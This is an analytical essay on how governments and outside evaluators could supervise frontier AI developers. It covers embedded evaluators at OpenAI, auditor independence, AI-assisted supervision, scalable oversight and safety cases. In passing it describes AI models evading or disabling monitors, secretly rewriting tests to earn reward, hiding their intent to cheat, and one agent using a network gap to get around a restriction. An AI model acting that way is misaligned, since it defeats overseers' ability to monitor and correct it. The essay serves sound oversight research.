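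Later in September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Software researchers often give companies this time so that attackers don't learn about a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that the company ignored its own rules, because attackers can't exploit that finding.

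On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job.

Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate its four claims about subversion. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including behaviour OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within its agreed access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without achieving the task's purpose. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

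Transluce is unusually open about the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and must approve each member of the team. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though the two organizations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

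Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more damaging, because internal use is a large part of the reason to embed outside evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors could learn of a serious problem with an internal model that the public would not hear about.

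Apollo's terms, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are better in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would at least know that something was missing, and a long list of refusals would itself be informative.

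Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside Apollo's pre-approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Charnock and colleagues expected embedded evaluators to hear informally about concerns that employees had not raised with management, and this rule makes that much less likely. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

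Transluce's six weeks probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Apollo's assessment might reach AAL-2 on the terms OpenAI announced, since Apollo has months to work and was to have access to training data, monitoring records and some staff. An employee who can read internal messages and question colleagues freely has something closer to AAL-3.

Apollo may get less access than OpenAI announced. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing. Nightingale thought the access was too narrow to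 assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

The two sides may still settle this dispute. OpenAI let the evaluators in though the law did not require it, and Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad of that but also say plainly that the company has not kept Altman's pledge. The dispute shows how little an outside evaluator can do when a company refuses a request. Apollo could complain in public or leave, while a supervisor in the same position could order the company to produce the records.

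### The White House accord

OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge from two weeks earlier, and fears that it is quietly retreating to the accord's weaker commitments.

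The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. That is awkward but easy to fix, as long as the contracts let the auditors apply the standards once they exist. The more important problem is that the companies choose and hire their own auditors.

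Some legislatures have gone beyond voluntary promises. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI law. New York's proposed successor to the RAISE Act includes state licences for auditors, which would also give the state some control over who does the work.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The company can apply this pressure without a bribe by replacing a strict auditor the next year, which other auditors will notice.

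The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter meant to limit this pressure. Its more than 100 signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. They say that frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Each developer should have several evaluators, who should be free to disagree in public. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board without going through management, and to question staff candidly and alone. The company should have a limited time to remove information from reports, and should remove it only to protect things like security, privacy and critical intellectual property. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory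 lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

OpenAI's programme meets some of these conditions. It has four evaluators, and at least two have negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and desks. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and may ask it to remove any non-public information, a much wider category than the forum would allow. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. A supervisor shouldn't count Goodfire's work as an independent check, even if it is excellent and makes OpenAI's models safer.

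An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one kind of pressure, but it then needs other funding, and donors may lose interest. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and developers to offer standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from somebody other than the company under audit. A supervisor could charge developers a levy and use it to pay evaluators at a fixed rate.

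A central body could assign evaluators to developers, so that developers could not choose a lenient one, though they could still object to one with a conflict of interest. Good evidence for this comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

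A supervisor of AI systems could copy most of this, but repeating the measurements would be hard. A second inspector can check a chimney's emissions with another probe. Two competent evaluators of an AI model, however, might disagree about whether it is inclined to deceive its developers, and the supervisor might not be able to tell which one had done poor work. It could still check whether the evaluators ran the tests they described and whether another team gets the same results.

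Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can examine a frontier developer. Those that can are specialised, so a random draw might send Goodfire to review a company's management, which is outside its speciality. The supervisor could instead assign evaluators by speciality and rotate them every few years. The accreditation programme might enlarge the pool in time, especially if the work became steady enough for new organisations to enter. But if the supervisor accredits weak evaluators to fill the gaps, developers will receive certificates that mean very little.

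Assignment also needs a law behind it. A developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily can simply refuse one it dislikes.

### A FINRA for AI

Another way to avoid the limits of government pay and hiring is to create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency. In July 2026, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and the US administration both floated such a body for AI. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which most American securities brokers must join. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

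A body funded by its members' fees could help solve the expertise problem because it could pay more than a government agency and hire people straight from the industry. Its permanent examiners could learn about each developer over several years and compare developers with one another. Unlike Apollo in its work with OpenAI, they could also punish a company that withheld its records.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm pays for much of its budget or could easily control it. An AI version might have five important members, each paying a large share of its budget and employing many of the people it would want to hire. The public agency above it would need enough experts of its own to notice if the rules had become too lenient. A FINRA for AI would therefore reduce the number of specialists the government needs but make the remaining ones more important.

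### What the supervisor still has to do

Embedded evaluators have some of the information a supervisor would have, but no supervisory authority. Under the November agreements, they report to OpenAI, its board committee and, with restrictions, the public. Charnock and colleagues propose taking particularly serious or unresolved problems to a government body, but only where other forms of governance have failed to deal with them.

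A supervisor would want to receive evaluators' findings early. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3 an oversight body should receive the complete reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. The supervisor could fill that role and receive the evaluators' reports at the same time as the developer's own. It would need fewer staff than if it ran all the tests itself, but they would have to understand the reports well enough to ask why an evaluator had skipped an obvious test.

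Outside specialists will face some of the same limits as the examiners they help. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

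## The case for examining AI with AI

The Hugging Face attack was a single incident, but a supervisor could receive that much material from every developer all year round. Neither well-paid examiners nor borrowed specialists can read as fast as AI agents write. Some researchers and officials conclude that supervisors need their own AI to do most of the reading. This is awkward when the supervised firms are AI developers, because one of them will often have made the best AI for the job.

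### Why bank supervisors may need AI

Most of the detailed thinking comes from finance. In their Systemic Risk Centre essay, Danielsson and Uthemann start from incentives. A supervisor normally influences a bank through its people, who don't want to lose their bonuses or reputations. This stops working once the bank hands decisions to AI, because penalties don't deter an algorithm. The AI can also search for gaps in the rules faster than officials can respond. For instance, it might structure a trade so that the bank has to hold less capital against it.

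They think the authorities can do little to slow this down, since a bank that holds back will lose business to banks that don't. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson describes an arms race that the authorities currently seem set to lose. They could narrow the gap, but the divisions that supervise banks would have to take charge of AI themselves instead of leaving it to the IT department.

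If the two systems were directly linked, a supervisor's AI could present a bank's AI with an imaginary shock and see what it does. The Bank of England took a step in this direction in 2024 with a simulated crisis in which participants could adapt their strategies as conditions changed. Two AI systems could presumably run through thousands of such scenarios in the time people need for one. An examiner at an AI developer could use the same method, for example by giving a coding agent thousands of slightly different opportunities to switch off its own monitor.

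There is another reason to watch AI while it works. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper partly funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that supervisors usually find out what went wrong at one firm after a failure, then warn the others. But an agent may respond differently to the same request the next time, and its explanation of what it did may have no connection with the real cause, so supervisors learn little about the next failure by investigating the last one. The obvious alternative is to monitor agents continuously, which only software can do at this scale. However, the paper warns that training may also teach agents to get around their monitors.

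### Whose AI the supervisor would use

Danielsson and Uthemann are wary of commercial AI, especially from foreign companies, because confidential data could leak. A supervisor could build its own system, but a good one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. The supervisor could instead adapt an open-source model, though they suspect most authorities lack the money and staff to do this well. They prefer a compromise in which a domestic company sets up a system that the authority controls. Authorities in several countries could also train a model together through federated learning, in which each trains it on its own data and shares only the weights.

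Buying AI from a domestic company works for a bank supervisor because the seller isn't the bank. In the United States, though, the domestic companies with the best AI are the ones an AI supervisor would be supervising. An AI supervisor that followed Danielsson and Uthemann's reasoning might therefore have little choice but to use tools made by the firms it supervises, although they don't suggest doing so. It could avoid depending on any company by running an open model on its own computers, but a model weaker than the system under examination might miss the same problems that the examiners were missing.

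A supervisor could use an open model to sort and summarise documents, which is most of the reading, and a frontier model for the difficult questions. It could also use one developer's model to examine another's. This would at least prevent a company's AI from being used to assess that company, but developers would want firm guarantees that their secrets couldn't reach a rival.

The main objection to examining AI with AI is that it is circular, because the supervisor would base its verdict on the kind of system it is meant to judge. Supporters can reply that, realistically, nobody would otherwise examine most of the material.

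### The plan at Britain's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has received the most developed official proposal. Its board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance, and *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends an "agentic supervisory model". At present, firms gather evidence and send in reports, which supervisors read before deciding what to ask next. Under the new model, the FCA's AI agents would sort what firms send, compare the evidence with what the FCA expects, draft requests for missing evidence and track unresolved problems. In time, they could deal directly with the firms' own agents.

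Mills describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. An operator uses it as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts alongside it. A consultant receives recommendations from the AI but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer lets it act within agreed limits and watches the results. The FCA would go no further than the approver role. An agent could prepare a finding against a firm, but a human supervisor would have to approve it.

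Approval can become a formality. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who receive AI recommendations will eventually stop thinking independently and rubber-stamp them. An examiner with 200 drafts to approve by the end of the day may not read the last 150 closely. Requiring approval may also be too slow in an emergency. Danielsson and Uthemann want automated facilities that could lend to banks during a crisis that unfolds within minutes, an arrangement closer to Mills's observer role.

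The model would also help the FCA find problems that no single firm can see. Suppose fifty lenders use the same AI model, and an update makes it slightly more likely to reject a certain kind of customer. Each lender sees a small change that doesn't seem worth investigating, while a regulator with data from all fifty could see the pattern. This is like the horizontal examinations that bank supervisors introduced after 2008, but it would be continuous.

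In another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, calls for "superintelligent" supervision, using the word to describe the supervisor rather than the AI being supervised. He argues that supervisors have more information about the banking system than anybody else and could use it far better with the right technology and culture. A bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. Hsu would automate checks of routine requirements and documents, follow medium-sized risks through the bank's own risk reports and audits, and save full examinations for the most serious issues. He leaves most of the practical steps for later.

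Mills adds that the agents would need verified identities, limits on what they may do, and auditable records. Firms would have to supply more structured data, and small firms would need longer to adapt. AI developers might find the technical side easier than a small insurance broker would, though their code and research notes would be hard to turn into structured data. The FCA's board still has to decide whether to accept the recommendation, but according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA indicated at the review's launch that it expects to move towards the new model.

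### What supervisors use AI for now

Financial supervisors were far from doing this when researchers last surveyed them. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports on 42 financial authorities that answered a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, between January and March 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. Just one had a supervisory process that staff couldn't complete without it.

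Supervisors mostly used AI for office work, such as drafting reports and summarising or translating documents, often with public tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Some of the tools in development were more ambitious. One authority was building a system to read the minutes of bank board meetings and assess how far each director dominated the discussion. Another was developing a tool to check the plans that large banks must keep for surviving a crisis. It looks for the required elements, gives reasons for its findings and marks the parts a person should review. When authorities tried to make such tools part of their normal work, the problems they mentioned most were low staff acceptance and inaccurate answers.

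*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, presents a larger and more recent survey. It covers 130 central banks and regulators and 352 financial firms, which responded between October 2025 and January 2026. About 20% of the regulators said they had reached an advanced stage of adopting AI, compared with 40% of the firms. Nearly half of the regulators had not gone beyond exploring it. Regulators used AI most often for market surveillance, where 31% were at least piloting it. For supervision and inspection, only 5 of 108 had fully deployed AI and another 21 were running pilots. Since the respondents volunteered and assessed themselves, the true figures may be lower.

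Money and skills seem to explain part of the delay. A third of regulators in rich countries had reached an advanced stage, compared with a tenth in emerging and developing economies. Regulators most often blamed a lack of training, a shortage of talent, poor data and old technology. Some use probably doesn't show up in official plans. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expected AI to spread by stealth even at cautious authorities, and most of the tools in Prenio's survey were optional for supervisors.

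Many supervisors already depend on the big developers. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models, and 24% used no foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT). Among the firms they supervise, 76% also reported using OpenAI's models. If a bank and its supervisor rely on the same model, they may both miss the same problem. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reports that only 24% of supervisors collect data on which firms are adopting AI, so most would struggle to find out how often they share a model with the firms they oversee.

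### How a weaker judge might use a stronger AI

The tools in these surveys mainly save time by finding and summarising things that a supervisor could have read and understood. An examiner at a frontier developer may also have to judge work that no person can follow, and a summary of that work is little help if the examiner cannot tell whether it is right. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. The main methods include task decomposition, critique and debate.

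Suppose a developer claims that none of the AI agents working inside the company can escape its monitoring, and the evidence runs to millions of lines of code and logs. With task decomposition, an AI system breaks the claim into smaller questions, such as whether every agent's activity reaches the monitor and who can change the monitor's settings. It keeps dividing these questions until a person could answer each one from a single log or a few lines of code. Other copies of the AI answer most of the questions, and the examiner checks a sample of the answers. The examiner also has to check that the list of questions is complete, because it won't cover a way of escaping the monitor that nobody thought of.

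In critique, a second AI system looks for mistakes in the first one's work and reports them to the examiner. During METR's visit to Anthropic, it took an expert to find the software setting that undermined the company's monitors. If an AI critic had pointed to the setting, a much less skilled examiner could have changed it on a test system and watched how the monitors responded.

In a debate, one model defends the developer's claim, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who has won. Suppose the claim is true only if ten smaller claims are all true, each of those depends on ten more, and each of those on another ten. That makes 1,000 basic facts, far too many for the judge to check. But at each of the three levels, the attacker picks the one claim out of ten that it thinks is false, which leaves the judge a single fact to check. If the developer's claim is true, the attacker will lose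 whichever claims it picks. If it is false, at least one of the 1,000 facts is false, and a good attacker will lead the judge to a false one. The judge can ignore the other 999 because the attacker had an incentive to pick a false fact if there was one.

Critique and debate both rely on the assumption that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Decomposition relies on a similar assumption, that a person can check the small pieces of a job that is too big to check whole. These assumptions are plausible for software bugs, missing tests and false statements about what a log contains, but much less so when the flaw is a matter of judgement. In the research sessions that Anthropic collected, a critic who said at the time that the researcher was making a mistake might have been right, but an examiner would have had no quick way to confirm it.

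The critic also has to find the flaw and report it. A copy of the model that made a mistake may well repeat it, and a deceptive model could withhold the flaws it finds from the examiner. Using a critic from a different developer should help with both problems, and a supervisor with authority over all the developers could require this. A critic is also unhelpful if it raises 500 plausible but mistaken objections, because nobody has time to check them all.

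### Deferring to AI advisors

In all three methods, a person still looks at some evidence and decides. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if that becomes impossible. It describes four kinds of argument a developer could use to show that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe.

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
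- **Control:** it couldn't cause one because of the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisors say that it is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as AI improves. Inability arguments stop working once a system is capable enough to do serious damage, and control arguments get harder to make as it gets better at evading restrictions. Eventually AI systems and the settings they work in may become so complex that people can justify their safety only by asking other AI systems. Regulators already rely on human experts whose reasoning they can't fully check, and the paper presents deference as an extension of that practice.

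A deference argument requires AI advisors to judge safety at least as reliably as the people who would otherwise decide, and to be trustworthy enough to give their best judgement every time. The usual way to establish that an advisor is reliable is to compare its past advice with what happened, but this is difficult for rare disasters. Danielsson (2025) makes a similar point about banking in *AI and financial stability*, where crises occur about once every 43 years, so AI has little to learn from. An AI advisor could build an excellent record on small incidents without showing that it would recognise the beginning of a catastrophe.

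The second condition requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisor itself. For example, someone has to show that it isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably take fundamental research advances. Deference still requires showing that some powerful AI system is trustworthy, but it may reduce the work, because a supervisor could study one advisor very thoroughly and then use it to assess many others.

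The paper also suggests that regulators review a "risk case", which argues against the AI system, alongside each safety case. AI advisors could help write the risk case while people kept the final decision. A more cautious supervisor could defer only to warnings, so that an advisor's objection could delay a release but its approval could never be enough to allow one. A mistaken warning would then delay the release and cost the developer money, but a human examiner could still catch a mistaken approval.

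## The case for verifying how a system was developed

Even if AI does most of the reading, somebody still has to judge the system. An examiner who can't do that can use process verification instead, which means checking whether the developer did what it said it would do, including what data it trained the model on and whether it switched the monitoring on. Regulators of food and chemicals moved towards this approach in the 1990s, for reasons that apply fairly well to AI.

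### When regulators should ask for a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. Technology-based rules tell firms which equipment or methods to use. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let firms decide how to reach it. Management-based rules require firms to plan by identifying their hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and correcting what goes wrong.

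A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. A technology-based rule works best when firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, because otherwise the required method will be wrong for many of them. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring plans, because firms know their own operations much better than the government does.

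American meat inspectors, for example, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is little use for detecting bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to map their production, find the points where they could control contamination, and set a limit for each. A plant might set a minimum temperature for its cooker and record the readings. If a reading falls below the minimum, the plant has to find the cause, fix it and keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors can take their own samples, and they can also read the plan and the records, which let them identify a cooker that was too cold without having to see any bacteria.

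Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions for requiring plans. There is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and the technology changes every few months, so a rule requiring a particular test would soon be out of date.

But a firm that knows how to reduce a risk may still not want to pay for it. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect the costly parts of their plans if the regulator can't make them take the public goal seriously. Some laws do little to prevent this. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. Federal rules on chemical accidents are stricter. Firms must certify their operating procedures every year and audit compliance every three years, and environmental officials can arrive unannounced to check whether a plant is following its plan. A supervisor of AI developers would want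 something closer to the federal rules, since a developer could write a good monitoring plan and then start training before the monitor was ready.

### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. Their supervisors expect them to control the risk that a model is wrong or misused, which is called model risk management. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published in April 2026, covers model development, validation and governance.

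Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which mortgages will default. Its developers should state what the model is for, justify their data and assumptions, and test it on loans they didn't use to build it. Validators independent of the developers should then check whether the model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it once it is in use. They need enough expertise to criticise the model and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The bank should also keep an inventory of its models, document them and say who is responsible for what. Its internal auditors check whether the validators are doing their job, generally without repeating the work.

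The bank's examiner can therefore review the model without building a rival one. The examiner can ask whether its validators reported to the person who built it, what they objected to, and how the bank responded. If the model predicted that 2% of the loans would default and 3% did, the examiner can ask when somebody noticed the difference.

An AI developer could organise itself in the same way, with an independent safety team as the validators. However, it would have fewer outcomes to compare its predictions with. A bank learns every month how many borrowers have stopped paying, but a developer can't safely wait for outcomes to test its prediction that its model won't cause a catastrophe. Validators would have to rely more on design reviews and tests, the parts of validation that need the most expertise.

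The April revision replaced guidance from 2011 and left out generative and agentic AI because, the agencies said, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, added in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026) that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that AI may need a different approach. The guidance also defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which poorly describes an agent that writes code or answers customers. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that fully validating such tools before use is "nearly impossible" because vendors keep updating them and staff find unplanned uses for them.

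These are mostly objections to validating a model in advance. A bank can still list its AI agents, record who approved each one and limit what they can do. The agencies also expect banks to govern these tools through their own risk management and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, have promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future".

Even so, banking is a weaker precedent than it seems. The supervisors with perhaps the most experience of examining models do not apply their main guidance to the kind of AI that frontier developers make. Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can act only if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

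### Checking four claims about subversion

A supervisor of frontier developers would have to work out for itself which records to ask for. Apollo's four claims about a model that might subvert its developers are a good test of how much an examiner could learn from those records.

One claim to verify is that training did not reward subversion. Apollo Research lists what an outsider could inspect, including copies of the model from different stages, its attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, the datasets, and how the developer responded to warning signs. An examiner with no technical background could compare the tasks used in training with the tasks the safety team reviewed. If the company used 400 and the team reviewed 388, the examiner has found a problem. But a specialist has to decide whether any of the tasks rewards subversion. For example, a harmless-looking coding task that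 gives points for passing tests also gives points to a model that secretly rewrites the tests. Someone then has to judge whether a model that learned this trick might also tamper with its monitor.

A developer who claims that strong tests don't bring out subversion should have a different set of records: a test plan written before testing began, the exact prompts and scoring rules, every result (including those from abandoned runs), and proof of which version it tested. An examiner can use these to check that the company ran the tests it planned and reported the bad results. An outside evaluator can repeat some of the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these evaluators usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and they sometimes find that a small change in wording changes what the model does. They can't always repeat a test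 exactly, because models vary from one run to the next and companies protect some of their methods.

Examiners still need technical judgement to decide whether the testing was strong. The records may show that a team spent 300 hours trying to make the model misbehave, but they won't show whether a better team would have succeeded in 30, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

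The third claim, that the model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally, depends on monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks this down into several requirements, including that the monitors cover every internal use, can detect a model running without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a concern because developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

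Coverage is the easiest of these to check. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI says it monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. An examiner could compare the company's records of computing use with the monitor's logs to find sessions that were not monitored. This check also has limits. The software setting that METR found at Anthropic caused the company's systems to mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors might have looked at the wrong things even if every session had a log entry.

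Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attempt at subversion. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a search exercise during training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. Any examiner can read that timeline and ask why the last step took so long. Judging whether this was subversion is harder. The agent got around a restriction its developers had deliberately set, but perhaps only to finish the exercise, and specialists could reasonably disagree about how worried to be.

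An examiner could use a drill to test the last claim, that somebody would notice if the model reasoned about subversion. The examiner would hide 100 transcripts containing such reasoning among thousands of ordinary ones, then count how many the monitor flagged and how many of those a person read. Drills would work for other safeguards too. For example, OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and an examiner could give the order and time how long the model takes to stop.

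A specialist would still have to judge whether the hidden transcripts resembled anything a capable model would write. The drill also assumes that models write down the reasoning they act on. OpenAI assesses how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before release, and notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. A model penalised in training for writing such things may stop writing them but continue to cheat, so the examiner would want to see the training records here too.

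An examiner without much technical knowledge could therefore show that some of these claims were unsupported, since one unmonitored group of agents would undermine the third claim. Showing that the claims are true is much harder. Even complete, good records only make them more likely, and someone still has to argue that the records support them.

### Safety cases

Developers can make that argument in a safety case. The developer starts with a conclusion, such as that it can safely continue a training run, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer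 could argue that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo Research thinks every safety case for a frontier model has to make its four claims.

A safety case also helps the examiner decide which records matter most. If the argument depends on a monitor covering every session, the examiner can start with the records of which sessions it covered. If engineers later exempt some sessions from monitoring, the argument no longer holds as written, and the examiner can point this out without judging the model.

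OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before staff can use it for ordinary work, and again before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

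The evidence changes from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model being aligned. The examiner's job gets harder as the model gains access, because an examiner can check fairly directly whether a network connection is blocked, but whether a model is aligned is a capability judgement.

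OpenAI also judges this evidence itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a procedure in which OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group may also check the decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. A supervisor would want to see the group's advice, especially if it was unfavourable, and to know what the leaders did next. If the group had approved 20 models in a row, the examiner should ask whether it had ever sent one back for more work.

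The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewers who only read a safety case can miss problems. The documents describe how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice, and they can go out of date. Reviewers need to know the subject and have experience with this kind of argument, and two good reviewers may still disagree. They also need to watch for common mistakes, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A supervisor would therefore need some people who can criticise the argument and others who can check on site whether the company is doing what it describes.

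### Who decides what a good process is

The main objection to process verification is that choosing the right process takes expertise the supervisor lacks. An examiner can confirm that a developer ran a test on the correct version, but only someone who understands the risk can say whether the test was worth running. Coglianese and Lazer note that it is often unclear what good management is, even in older industries. A developer could also exploit this uncertainty by promising very little. A company that promises to review 50 agent sessions a month will pass an inspection more easily than one that promises to review them all.

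Supporters can reply that a supervisor needs experts to write the standards but not to make every check. A few specialists, perhaps on loan from universities or outside evaluators, could set the standards once, and many more ordinary examiners could apply them. Bank supervisors, for example, worked from the 2011 guidance on models for 15 years.

AI standards would not last nearly that long. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack in July taught it that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model. A standard written in the spring might have required only isolation, and by summer examiners would have been checking the wrong thing. The specialists would have to keep revising their work, so the supervisor would need to keep at least some of them permanently.

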